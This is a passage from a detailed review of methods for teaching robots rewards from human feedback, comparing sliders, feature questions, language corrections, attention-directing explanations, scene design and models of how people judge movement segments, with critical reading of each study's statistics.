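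α isn't known in advance, so the robot has to estimate it together with the weights. Differences between people seem to matter for other numerical answers too. According to the survey *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a study by Yu and colleagues shows that numerical feedback can beat two-way feedback if the program takes the labellers into account.

People don't place a slider exactly, so the model adds a random error from a bell curve with standard deviation σ and rounds the result to the nearest tenth. Wilde and colleagues used σ = 0.1 in their main simulations but 0.35 in their studies with people. In the example with α = 1, positions within 0.1 of the labeller's answer correspond to caring about the person between 3 and 13 times as much as about the laptop. Positions within 0.35 correspond to every ratio from 1.4 upwards, including not caring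 about the laptop at all.

This noise removes much of the slider's advantage. If people's intended positions are spread evenly along the bar, the model implies that a slider answer gives about 2.4 bits of information on the intended position at σ = 0.1, compared with 1.2 bits for a choice that includes "About Equal". At σ = 0.35, the slider gives 0.9 bits and the choice gives 0.7.

The value of 0.35 for σ comes from three pilot participants, who each answered 20 slider questions and 10 choices. The program learned from 20 of each person's answers under different values of σ, and the researchers kept the value that best predicted the other ten. That value therefore reflects everything the model failed to explain about the three people, such as a missing feature, as well as imprecise use of the slider. Wilde and colleagues take the high value as a sign that their noise model may be inaccurate.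 They suggest learning σ during the session or dropping the assumption that the noise follows a bell curve.

### Two studies with a drink-serving robot

Eighteen people took part in the first study and 14 in the second, all remotely, watching videos of a Fetch robot serving a drink. The paper reports their ages and genders but not whether they had worked with robots. Participants answered ten questions with each method, plus ten random slider questions that the researchers set aside for testing. The plain choice included an "About Equal" button.

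| Method | Held-out answers (log-likelihood) | Final movement fits my preferences (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: choice, random questions | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| Study 1: slider, random questions | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| Study 1: slider, information gain | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| Study 2: choice, information gain | −46.0 | 4.2 |
| Study 2: slider, information gain | −28.8 | 4.5 |

The slider led to better predictions than the choice in both studies (p < .001). Ratings of the final movement did not differ significantly between the two, and the small differences went in opposite directions across the studies. Participants rated the choice as easier, at 4.5 against 3.8 in the first study and 4.6 against 3.6 in the second (p < .01). They did not find the slider more expressive, which surprised the researchers.

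Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten questions of either kind were enough to find a good trajectory in this task, because average ratings were already around 4. Predicting held-out answers also requires ranking mediocre trajectories correctly, and the slider may have helped with that. Their driving simulation supports this. After 20 questions chosen by information gain, the slider raised cosine similarity from 0.77 to 0.86, but relative reward only from 0.97 to 1.

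Since the held-out questions also used sliders, the program might have learned how people use a slider rather than what they want. To check, the researchers reanalysed the first study, testing predictions on three slider questions and three choices. Learning from slider answers still gave better predictions (p < .05).

The scores also look poor in absolute terms. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a prediction spread evenly over the slider's 21 positions would score −30.4 on ten questions. The best slider rewards scored barely better than this, and the rewards learned from choices scored much worse, which means that the program made confident predictions that turned out wrong.

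High noise can't explain this because it inflates the log-likelihood, as Wilde and colleagues warn. In their driving simulation with σ = 0.3, the slider and choice scores were almost the same. With people and an even higher σ, the scores differed by 15 to 17 points when both formats used the same question-selection method.

Some of the slider's lead may come from a poor model of how people make plain choices. In the simulations, the program treats a choice as a slider with only three positions, and the paper describes no other rule for the user studies. This rule assumes that people answer "About Equal" unless their preference would put a full slider beyond 0.5, so someone who picks A because of a slight preference would appear to have a strong one. The researchers defend the comparison as fair because choices did well under this rule in simulation, but their simulated teachers followed the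 same rule.

### Asking which feature made the difference

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, kept the plain choice and added a second question: which feature was most responsible for the preference? Their model says that people are more likely to name a feature when it has a large weight and differs a lot between the two trajectories:

P(person names feature i) ∝ exp(β_f · w_i · |φ_i(A) − φ_i(B)|).

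β_f is the rationality parameter for this second question. The extra answer can rescue a comparison that would otherwise be useless, such as one where the same coffee trajectory is better by 2 on both distances. If β_f = 1 and the labeller names distance from the person, belief in the "person" candidate rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

But the program treats the choice and the named feature as independent evidence, which they aren't if the labeller has overlooked something. Suppose the "person" candidate is true, but the labeller doesn't notice how close the cup comes to the person, so they pick B over A and name the laptop. The choice alone would lower the program's belief in the true candidate from 0.5 to 0.12, and the two answers together would lower it to 0.02.

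In a pilot with a few people, Basu and colleagues estimated β for the choices at 1.6 when they asked only for a choice and 5.65 when they also asked about features. They interpret the higher value as people choosing more accurately. Participants rated their agreement that feature questions had improved their ability to compare at 6 out of 7 on average.

However, with feature questions, the program also picked pairs that differed less overall and on fewer features. β measures reliability relative to the reward gap, so if the gaps were 3.5 times smaller and people made just as many errors, the estimated β would still rise from 1.6 to about 5.65. The increase therefore doesn't show that people made fewer errors.

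In the main study, ten students taught a simulated car with seven features, including speed, lane position and distance to other cars. They answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with the feature question, which they could skip. All ten had at least a year's driving experience, but the researchers don't report their experience with robots. Participants then chose between the trajectories that the two learned rewards produced in ten new traffic situations. They picked the trajectory from the reward learned with feature questions 74% of the time, and also rated it a better match for what they wanted (p < .001).

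This is direct evidence that the feature question improved the learned reward, since people judged the behaviour it produced in situations the program had not asked about. But it doesn't show that the feature question works better for the same effort, because 20 comparisons with a feature question can produce 40 answers. Both formats also used volume removal to pick questions, and plain comparisons might have done better with information gain.

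Letting people skip the feature question helped in simulation too. For one simulated teacher, the final probability of the true weights rose from 0.012 to 0.016. When the program also accounted for likely skips in choosing questions, the probability fell to 0.003. This surprised Basu and colleagues, who suspect that volume removal works badly with this model of skipping.

The method depends on people understanding the features, and a car's speed is easier to understand than the forces in a robot's joints. Answering questions about every feature also becomes tiring. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 36 online workers compare mushrooms with six features according to assigned rewards. One group of 12 only compared mushrooms, another also compared them feature by feature, and a third also described in words which features mattered.

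Asking feature by feature took significantly longer than plain comparisons and frustrated people more. The group that gave descriptions showed no significant increase in time or frustration, although an increase could easily go undetected with groups of 12. The rewards learned from this group's answers were also the most accurate, especially when only a few features mattered.

Part of that gain comes from the features people didn't mention. Peng and colleagues assume that these made no difference to the choice. Their program swaps the values of an unmentioned feature between the two mushrooms and records the same preference again, which creates extra training data. The assumption is reasonable when workers read the reward from a written rule. But a labeller watching a robot may not mention a feature because they didn't notice it, and the program would then add made-up comparisons that treat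 the feature as irrelevant.

### Saying how the movement should change

In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, the robot shows one trajectory and the person types a correction, such as "move farther from the stove", without having to choose a feature from a list. Before anyone uses it, the program trains on pairs of trajectories with phrases that describe how they differ. It learns to represent each trajectory as a point and each phrase as a step from one point to another.

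When someone types a correction, the program adds the step to the trajectory it has just shown to get an imaginary, improved one. It then learns from two kinds of comparison, both under the Bradley-Terry model. The person should prefer the improved trajectory to the original, and to the trajectories that other phrases would have produced. The second kind assumes that people ask for the change that matters most to them.

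In the coffee example, suppose the robot shows A, the labeller asks it to stay farther from the person, and this request adds 1 to that distance. The first kind of comparison alone raises belief in the "person" candidate only from 0.5 to 0.59. If the program also assumes that the labeller prefers this change to an equal increase in distance from the laptop, the belief rises to 0.80. Most of the increase therefore comes from that assumption, which fails if the labeller mentions whatever is easiest to see or describe.

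The program can also misunderstand the phrase. In two simulated environments, it matched even clear phrases to the right direction of change in only 83–85% of test cases. The researchers say the method can't yet handle remarks like "Be careful around that stove."

Ten people tested the method on a real arm that had to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan. Each gave 20 language corrections and answered 20 comparisons; half started with corrections and half with comparisons. After every five questions, they rated the best trajectory under the reward learned so far. Ratings over the whole session were higher with language (p < .05), despite an unexplained dip between the fifth and tenth questions. Language also took 11.3% less time per question, including typing, because people had only one trajectory to watch. Nine people found language time-efficient and one found comparisons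 time-efficient, but eight found comparisons convenient and six found language convenient.

The later journal version, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives the participants' backgrounds. They were hardly novices, rating their experience on average at 3.1 out of 5 in robotics and 4.1 in machine learning, and seven had interacted with a robot before. They also took part in another experiment, in which they corrected the arm's movements in words for up to ten rounds. The instructions put that experiment first, so participants had probably practised giving corrections but not comparisons. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the results.

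The instructions also told participants to aim to pick up the spoon and avoid the pan, and gave example phrases for each. The training phrases were based on these same goals and the robot's speed, so people with their own aims might ask for changes that the program had never learned.

Ten more people, all of whom had interacted with robots, gave corrections both to random trajectories and to ones chosen by information gain. They rated the learned movements slightly higher with information gain, but not significantly so. There were only 32 trajectories to choose from, so 20 random ones would cover much of the set.

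### More information and more ways to be wrong

The three formats tested on robots have different kinds of evidence behind them.

| | Effect on the robot's final movement | Effect on predicting held-out answers | Recorded experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider (Wilde and colleagues) | No significant difference | Better | None reported |
| Feature question (Basu and colleagues) | Preferred 74% of the time | Not tested | Driving only |
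| Language (Hirota and colleagues) | Rated higher | Not tested | Robotics, machine learning, contact with robots |

The evidence that feature questions and language improve the learned reward is therefore stronger than the evidence for the slider. The choice of tasks could partly explain this, because the slider was tested where plain choices already led to satisfactory movements. No study compared the three formats with each other or compared novices with experienced people.

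The richer formats also allow errors that can't occur with a plain choice. Someone can move a slider in the right direction but too far, name the most visible feature instead of the most important one, or phrase a sensible request in a way the program misinterprets. None of the three robot studies repeated questions to measure how often these errors occurred.

It is also hard to tell whether an unexpected answer is an error when people answer each question only once. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated short clips of simulated movement and often gave different ratings to clips with similar programmed rewards. The paper treats this as a sign of preferences that the programmed reward leaves out, but inconsistent use of the rating scale would produce the same pattern. Rewards trained on these ratings still performed almost as well as rewards trained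 on simulated ratings.

The effort a richer answer takes depends on its form. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes two-way ratings as quick and easy to give, but notes that the robot needs more of them. Putting a number on a preference seems to be harder than describing it. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), a robot arm touched 11 people on the arm or abdomen. Ten of them preferred describing the contact they wanted over setting its strength, and describing it was also less mentally demanding.

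For some users, the number of questions matters more than the effort of each answer. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, showed videos of an assistive robot to ten adults with paralysis. Participants took just over six minutes on average to comment freely on the robot's behaviour. Comparing every pair of settings would have required 153 answers, and participants gave about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes.

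Shankar and colleagues found that participants experienced much less workload when giving free comments than when answering 153 comparisons, but a robot that chose its comparisons well would have needed far fewer. Their program also turned the comments into fixed rules for speed, distance and notifications, not a reward function. The study shows that people with severe motor impairments can describe what they want without exhausting themselves, but it did not measure how accurate a reward learned from those descriptions would be.

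## Telling people what to attend to

A slider or a typed correction lets labellers report only what they have noticed, and many first-time labellers in the FARPLS study had overlooked features. In October 2026, Merker and colleagues tested a robot that first names the feature it is unsure about and asks the labeller to focus on it.

### Features that the demonstrations leave open

The method starts after someone has demonstrated the task to the robot. Suppose the demonstrator guides the arm ten times, paying attention to the cup's angle and its distance from the person but giving little thought to the laptop. The cup then passes the laptop at many different distances. The demonstrator may not mind how close it comes, or may mind a lot but have been too busy with everything else. In the second case, distance from the laptop is an underspecified feature, meaning that it matters to the person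 but the demonstrations contain little evidence of that.

If each feature has its own β, a demonstrator's movements depend only on the product of each feature's weight w and its β. A demonstrator who doesn't care about the laptop (w = 0) therefore moves the same way as one who isn't attending to it (β = 0), and more demonstrations of the same kind would not distinguish the two.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026) describes how to find the features worth asking about. Features that people neglect vary more from one demonstration to the next than features they are controlling. To judge whether a feature was neglected, the program compares its variation with that of simulated demonstrators who did or did not attend to it. A language model also screens out features that a typical person would consider unnecessary for the task, such as distance from the apple.

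### How one ignored feature reverses an answer

When a labeller compares two trajectories D and E, the Bradley-Terry model with these separate β values becomes

P(person picks E) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βᵢ wᵢ [φᵢ(E) − φᵢ(D)])),

where the sum runs over the features. Suppose D scores 3 on distance from the person and 0 on distance from the laptop, and E scores 2 and 3. The labeller's true weights are 0.8 for the person and 0.6 for the laptop.

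| What the labeller attends to | β for person, laptop | Reward gap in favour of E | Chance of picking E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both distances | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Only the person | 1, 0 | −0.8 | 31% |
| Only the laptop | 0, 1 | 1.8 | 86% |

A labeller who sees both distances usually picks E, because the extra room around the laptop outweighs the slightly closer pass by the person. A labeller who overlooks the laptop usually picks D.

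Suppose the robot already knows the weight on the person and thinks that the laptop's weight is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0. If it assumes full attention, an answer of D lowers its belief in 0.6 from 0.5 to 0.28, so it treats an oversight as evidence that the person doesn't care about the laptop. If it sets the laptop's β to 0, its belief stays at 0.5, which avoids this error but also means that the robot learns nothing about the laptop from the answer.

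A robot can't see what a labeller is attending to, so Merker and colleagues have it ask the labeller to focus on the laptop. The robot keeps the laptop's β at its usual value and sets every other β to 0. This assumes that labellers do exactly as asked and ignore the cup's angle and the person while they choose.

### Starting from a flat belief

The method also changes the robot's belief before the first comparison. Normally the robot would carry over its belief from the demonstrations, and if those neglected the laptop, it may start almost sure that the laptop doesn't matter. Suppose it gives the true weight of 0.6 a probability of only 0.05, and the labeller attends to both distances and picks E every time. The robot then needs four answers to raise that probability above one half. Starting from 0.5, a single answer raises it to 0.70.

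Merker and colleagues call their corrected starting belief the informed prior. For features that the demonstrator handled well, it keeps what the robot learned, summarized as a bell curve. For underspecified features, it is flat, so no weight starts out more likely than another. For irrelevant features, it is concentrated near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then in the underspecified features, so choosing questions by information gain produces pairs that differ in those features.

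In simulations of the coffee task and of an arm carrying a utensil past a stove, the informed prior gave a normalized reward 13.0% higher than the standard method's after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. These are averages over 20 combinations of task and neglected features. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in a stove task with two neglected features.

In these simulations, the program had to detect the neglected features itself, and it sometimes flagged one that the demonstrator had handled well. When it did, it discarded good evidence, and its reward was lower until the answers made up for the lost evidence.

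### Twelve people and four conditions

In the user study, participants answered with or without the informed prior and with or without an explanation that named the neglected feature, in every combination. The neglected feature was distance from the laptop in one task and distance from the person in the other. Before every condition, the experimenters repeated all four objectives of the assigned reward.

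A simulated demonstrator, not the participants, produced the flawed demonstrations by ignoring one feature completely, and every participant began each task with the same set. The study therefore tests a way of correcting for a neglected feature but does not measure how often people neglect features. The 12 participants were 23.8 years old on average, and the paper does not report their experience with robots.

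After ten questions, both the informed prior (F(1,11) = 126.68, p < .001) and the explanation (F(1,11) = 71.92, p < .001) had raised the normalized reward. Their interaction was also significant and positive (F(1,11) = 15.33, p = .002), so the two together raised the reward by more than the sum of their separate effects.

An F value compares the average effect with how much the effect varies between people. With 12 participants, an F value of 126.68 means the average benefit of the prior was about 3.2 times its standard deviation across participants. The ratio for the explanation is 2.4. The table gives the same kind of ratio for each condition's gain over the plain condition.

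| | Neither | Explanation only | Prior only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in reward over "neither", in standard deviations | – | 1.55 | 1.36 | 5.84 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 24.7 | 17.6 | 25.1 | 17.2 |
| Average preference rank (1 is best) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 3.00 | 2.08 |

The explanation alone and the prior alone did not differ significantly (p = .976). The ratios measure how consistent the gains were, not how large. Merker and colleagues plot the average rewards without printing their values, so it is harder to judge how much better the robot would behave.

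The results are consistent partly because everyone began with the same belief. They would have varied more if each person had taught the robot in their own way. The p-values account for differences between people but not between sets of demonstrations, and each task had only one set. If that set was unusually misleading, the prior had more to correct. The simulations ease this concern somewhat, because they repeated every combination five times with different random draws.

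Participants who had an explanation found it easier to choose (p = .002) and better understood what the questions were for (p = .026). The explanation did not significantly change whether they felt that the questions covered the important parts of the task (p = .113). Habibian and colleagues had proposed choosing questions that reveal what a robot has learned, and an explanation can reveal this in a sentence.

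The preference ranking showed no significant difference either (p = .231), although both conditions with an explanation had better average ranks. With 12 people, a moderate preference could easily go undetected. Two participants gave reasons for disliking the explanation. One wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and the other liked balancing the objectives without help. The first complaint matters for the learned reward because the program assumes that people ignore the other features entirely.

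Comparisons were also physically much easier than demonstrations. Merker and colleagues compared the workload ratings from their two explanation conditions with those of the 12 people in the May study who had demonstrated movements after an explanation. Physical demand averaged 3.8 out of 100 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations (p = .002). Overall workload was not significantly different, at 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations.

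### How much of the gain came from attention?

According to the paper, an explanation changes three things at once. The labeller hears what to focus on, the program interprets the answer as though the labeller considered nothing else, and the program picks different questions because information gain relies on the same interpretation. The study measured the combined effect and doesn't report how many individual answers were wrong.

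The May experiment did separate the first two changes, though it used demonstrations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, 12 people with moderate robot experience (4.2 out of 7 on average) guided a physical arm carrying a mug. Beforehand, the robot gave no guidance, performed the movement it currently rated best, or named the feature it was unsure about. The program then added each person's three demonstrations to a fixed set of earlier ones and relearned the reward.

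Normalized reward rose by 0.021 after explanations, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot had performed its own movement. The explanation condition was significantly better than both others (p < .001). However, only the explanation condition used separate β values for the old and new demonstrations. Even with explanations, the reward fell by 0.017 when the program treated all demonstrations alike. The three conditions no longer differed significantly when the program used separate β values in all of them (all p ≥ .183).

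Most of the measured gain therefore depended on how the program weighted the demonstrations. The explanation still mattered because it supported the program's assumption that people were attending to the named feature. But there is only weak evidence that explanations made the demonstrations themselves more useful. Merker and colleagues do not report the equivalent test for comparisons.

Most participants in the May study reported emphasizing the feature that the robot named in its explanation, whereas they often guessed the wrong feature after only watching the robot move. With explanations, they were also less careful about the other features. When the robot asked about distance from the person, the spread of distances from the laptop was more than three times as wide as without guidance.

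The named feature's standard deviation between participants also rose, from 0.022 to 0.099 in the task about the person, while its average barely changed, from 0.412 to 0.418. Some participants took the robot's uncertainty about a distance as a request to show a safe working distance, and others as a request to stay as far away as possible, so their demonstrations shifted the learned reward in opposite directions.

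The October study used nearly the same sentence, so its participants may have split in the same way. Someone who only wants the cup at a safe distance has no reason to pick the farther of two safe trajectories. A weighted sum can't represent that preference. The assigned objective was to "stay away from the laptop", which favours the reading that farther is better and may have hidden the problem.

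### Why explanations can stop helping

In simulation, explanations helped the robot learn quickly about a neglected feature. But when only one feature was underspecified, the reward peaked after a few questions and then declined. Answers based only on the laptop don't show how to weigh it against the other features. In the example above, suppose two labellers both give the laptop a weight of 0.6, but one gives the person a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2. If they look only at the laptop, both would pick E 86% of the time, so no number of these questions could distinguish them.

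The limit on the length of the weight vector makes this worse. As the estimated weight on the laptop grows, the other weights have to shrink. If it reaches 0.9, the others can have a combined length of at most 0.44, even though no answer gave evidence that they matter less.

Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the instruction once the robot has learned enough about the neglected feature. They leave open when to do this and whether changing the instruction midway would confuse people.

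The simulations and the user study gave opposite results for explanations without the informed prior. In simulation, adding explanations to the standard method led to a lower reward than giving none. With the 12 participants, it led to a higher reward (p = .001). One possible reason is that ten questions were too few for the harm to show. Another is that the simulated teacher considers every feature equally on every question when it gets no explanation. The simulation therefore leaves out the main reason to explain, which is that real labellers may overlook one of the four objectives unless it is named. Such oversights would fit the FARPLS results, but Merker and colleagues didn't measure what their participants looked at.

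The larger limitation is that the user study supplied the true list of neglected features. Outside an experiment, the robot would have to detect them itself. If it got them wrong, it would discard good evidence about one feature and direct the labeller's attention away from the feature that needed it. No participant in the study was given a wrong explanation.

The study also could not show whether an explanation changes what people want. Its participants already had their four objectives, but someone with no firm opinion about the laptop might start to care about it because the robot mentioned it.

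Merker and colleagues also tested learned rewards on a physical arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. They learned the rewards offline, then had the arm perform the highest-scoring movements. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the standard method still brought the knife substantially closer to it after ten questions than the informed prior did. One weakness in the features was that the program measured distance from the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass near the stove's edge and still score well. A labeller who followed the robot's instruction to attend to the stove might judge by distance from its edge instead.

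### Changing the scene so that people can see the difference

A robot can also make the relevant feature easier to notice by choosing what the labeller sees. Suppose a laptop and a bowl of fruit are side by side on a table, so any path over one also passes over the other. No comparison of paths in that scene can show which object the labeller minds the robot passing over. If the objects are moved apart, the robot can ask the labeller to compare a path over the laptop with a path over the fruit.

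*CRED* (March 2026), short for Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design, automates this. The program draws weight vectors from its current belief and keeps a few that point in very different directions. For each one, it plans the trajectory that would be best if those weights were true. It then computes the information gain of each pair of trajectories and keeps the pair with the highest. An outer search repeats this in different simulated scenes, made by moving the objects on the table or changing the road surfaces, to find the scene with the most informative pair.

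The researchers recruited 25 people from a university campus and compared CRED with two other methods. One picked the most informative pairs from random trajectories in random scenes. The other kept the scene fixed and showed variations on the trajectory that the robot currently rated best. Participants answered six questions per task with each method. They saw the trajectories as arrows drawn over the scene, which probably made it easy to notice where each path went.

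All participants had already received instructions on what to attend to. In the tabletop task, the robot should avoid passing over electronics, and in the navigation task, it should avoid asphalt roads. Participants also heard that the robot could cross grass but might use more energy doing so. Accuracy is the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a grid of possible feature values.

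| Median (interquartile range) | CRED | Random trajectories, random scenes | Variations on the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop: reward correlation | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.75 (0.08) | 0.51 (0.88) |
| Navigation: reward correlation | 0.78 (0.25) | 0.57 (0.21) | 0.38 (0.59) |
| Easy to choose (1 to 7) | 6.0 (1.75) | 4.5 (3.75) | 5.0 (2.00) |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 (1.33) | 2.67 (1.92) | 2.33 (1.00) |

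In the navigation task, CRED learned a significantly more accurate reward than both the variations method and random trajectories. In the tabletop task, its lead was significant over the variations method but not over random trajectories. The *CRED* project page omits this exception and claims a significant advantage over both methods.

The non-significant result is surprising, because the medians are 0.97 and 0.75 and most scores lie close to them. The likely reason is a few outliers, who the researchers suggest may not have followed the instructions. The researchers' test gives the most weight to the largest differences, so among 25 people, four whose results favoured the other method by the widest margins would be enough to prevent significance at the usual 0.05 level. Most participants probably did teach the robot better with CRED on the tabletop, but it worked very badly for a few.

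A correlation of 0.78 is modest for the navigation task. The true weights are −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass, −1 for path length and −0.1 each for paved and concrete surfaces. If these features varied equally on the grid, a robot that followed only the main instruction, penalizing asphalt and ignoring everything else, would reach a correlation of about 0.91, higher than the typical participant's robot did.

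Part of the trouble may be that participants never saw the weights. For example, two routes might differ only in that one crosses 20 metres of asphalt and the other 50 metres of grass. Counting both surface and length, the penalty is 120 for the asphalt and 150 for the grass, so the asphalt route has the higher true reward. Someone who followed the instruction to avoid asphalt would pick the grass, and the researchers' measure would count that choice against them.

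Random trajectories did much better with simulated teachers than with people in the navigation task. Among the alternatives that used random scenes, only they kept up with CRED in simulation. The researchers note that these trajectories don't have to reach the goal, so they are more varied but harder for people to interpret. People's ratings of how easy it was to choose fit that explanation. A simulated teacher doesn't have this difficulty, because it uses exact feature values however strange the path looks. The two results are not strictly comparable, though, because the simulations ran for more than six questions.

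## Answers that the robot's model misreads

Some movements stop before reaching their goal, like some of the random trajectories in the *CRED* study. People can judge such a movement by what has happened so far or by where the robot is heading. If they use one rule and the program assumes the other, their sensible and consistent answers look like errors. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested which rule people follow, using segments (short pieces of a movement) from a simulated grid where a van makes deliveries.

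### Two rules for judging a segment

The first rule is partial return, the reward the robot collects during a segment. Most methods assume that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return. The second rule is regret, which measures how far the robot's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. Under this rule, people prefer the segment with less regret.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between partial return and regret with two segments showing a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash but hasn't touched anything yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. Partial return favours the car that is about to crash, because the scrape is the only penalty in either segment, whereas regret favours the escape.

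If chance plays no part in the task, the regret of a segment is

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)],

where V is the most reward that the robot could still collect from a given position. A segment of perfect decisions has a regret of 0.

In a small example with the delivery task's rewards, the van is in a corridor, five moves to the left of its destination. Each move earns −1, except the move into the destination, which earns 50. The cell just left of the van holds a coin, which adds 1 every time the van enters the cell. The best plan is to drive straight to the destination, for a total of 46. In segment A the van moves onto the coin, back, and onto the coin again. In segment B it moves three cells towards the destination.

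| Segment | Partial return | Most it can still collect | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: coin, back, coin | −1 | 45 | 44 | 2 |
| B: three cells towards the destination | −3 | 49 | 46 | 0 |

Partial return favours segment A by 2, and regret favours segment B by 2. With either measure, the Bradley-Terry model at β = 1 gives the favoured segment a probability of 88%. A labeller who judges by regret will therefore probably pick B, but a program that assumes partial return gives that answer a probability of 12% and treats it as a mistake.

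The misreading gets worse when the program is still learning the rewards. Both segments contain three moves, so under partial return the cost of moving cancels out and only the two visits to the coin distinguish them. The program can fit a preference for B only by giving the coin a negative reward. A labeller who picks B every time would teach the van to avoid coins, although coins are good. Under regret, the same answer implies only that one coin is worth less than the cost of two moves, which is true.

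This mistake may be common, because many researchers train on real people's answers and assume that partial return produced them. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences. However, the two rules agree on movements that start from the same position, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, so the problem mainly affects clips cut from longer movements.

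### Which rule people followed

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants learned the rewards as amounts of money and were told to maximize the van's profit, so the reward was assigned to them. They practised by driving the van on maps that each taught one or two ideas. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long, on a ten-by-ten grid with coins, roadblocks, expensive brick roads and sheep. Hitting a sheep cost 50 and ended the trip.

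The researchers excluded 58 people who did poorly on a quiz about the task, and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 answers. The results therefore describe only about a third of the people recruited, those who understood the task and paid attention.

The regret model predicted their answers better. The researchers scored each model by its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each answer, so a lower score is better.

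| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Free mixture of the two rules' ingredients | 0.55 | 58% |

None of these models predicted the answers well, but the test was hard. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two rules disagree. Participants could also answer "same", and no model can score better than guessing on those answers.

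The free mixture gives separate weights to the reward collected, the prospects at the end of the segment and the prospects at the start. The weights fitted to people's answers were 1.0, 0.94 and −0.53. The regret model uses 1, 1 and −1, and the partial return model uses 1, 0 and 0. People gave almost as much weight to where the van ended up as to what it had collected, but they adjusted for its starting position only about half as much as the regret model does.

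The researchers also tried to improve each model by assuming that people sometimes answer completely at random, but this did not lower any model's loss. Changing the rule therefore explained answers that allowing for carelessness could not. The exclusions may have contributed to this result, because they had already removed many careless people.

Assuming regret also led to better driving when there were few answers to learn from. With 18 to 90 answers, it produced near-optimal driving more often than assuming partial return did. With about 180 answers or more, both rules always produced near-optimal driving. Partial return did this well only after the researchers collected a second batch of answers designed to improve its results. With the first batch alone, it produced worse driving than random moves.

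Under the partial return model, the first batch of comparisons can't show whether the reward for each move is -1 or +1, because the two segments in each pair have the same number of moves. Adding the same amount to the reward for every move changes both totals equally, so the difference between them stays the same. The sign matters because a van penalized for each move hurries to its destination, while one rewarded for each move drives around forever. The second batch reveals the sign because it included pairs in which one trip ended sooner than the other.

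The regret model has its own weakness, because it assumes that labellers can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues expect this to be less true of people with less expertise. Under this model, the FARPLS interviewee who stopped worrying about knocked-over cans may have kept the same reward and changed only his idea of what the robot could still do after a can fell. A program that assumes he knew this from the start would misread his early answers.

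### Teaching people the program's rule

When people and the program use different rules, researchers can change the program or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used the same simulated delivery task and again taught everyone the rewards first, then tested three ways of moving people's answers towards either rule.

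The first was to display each segment's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. This was only a proof of concept, because calculating the number requires the true reward, which is what the robot is meant to learn from people's answers.

The second was training, in which participants learned to calculate either the "score so far", which is partial return, or the "biggest possible final score", which is partial return plus the most the van could still collect. The biggest possible final score ranks two segments with the same start exactly as regret does. Participants practised on 18 pairs and got feedback on 12 of them. In the comparisons, they were then asked directly which path had the higher score of the kind they had learned, so the experiment tested training and a new question together.

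The third changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return group was asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and the regret group was asked which path reflected "better decision-making".

The researchers also repeated the training experiment with a new task. People learned a rule with the van, then compared segments of a spaceship's journey, with different rewards. The table compares each group with its control group.

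| Method | Rule taught or suggested | People (method, control) | Answers closer to the rule? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | Partial return | 39, 42 | Yes (p < .01) | Better |
| Number displayed | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes (p < .01) | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes (p < .01) | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes (p < .01) | Better |
| Training, then new task | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes (p < .01) | Better |
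| Training, then new task | Regret | 10, 10 | No | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9, 9 | Yes (p < .05) | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | Not significantly | Better |

The evidence that people can learn to answer by a rule is fairly strong. The evidence about the learned reward is weaker, because the researchers judged it from curves of how often the van drove nearly optimally, without a statistical test. The p-values come from comparing individual answers, and most groups had only nine or ten people, so one person's habits could affect about a tenth of a group's answers.

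Fitting the rule better didn't always lead to a better reward. People trained in partial return followed that rule closely, but the van drove worse after learning from their answers than from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of partial return, that very different rewards can produce the same answers. Only 72 of the 500 pairs included a trip that ended early, the kind that reveals the penalty for a move.

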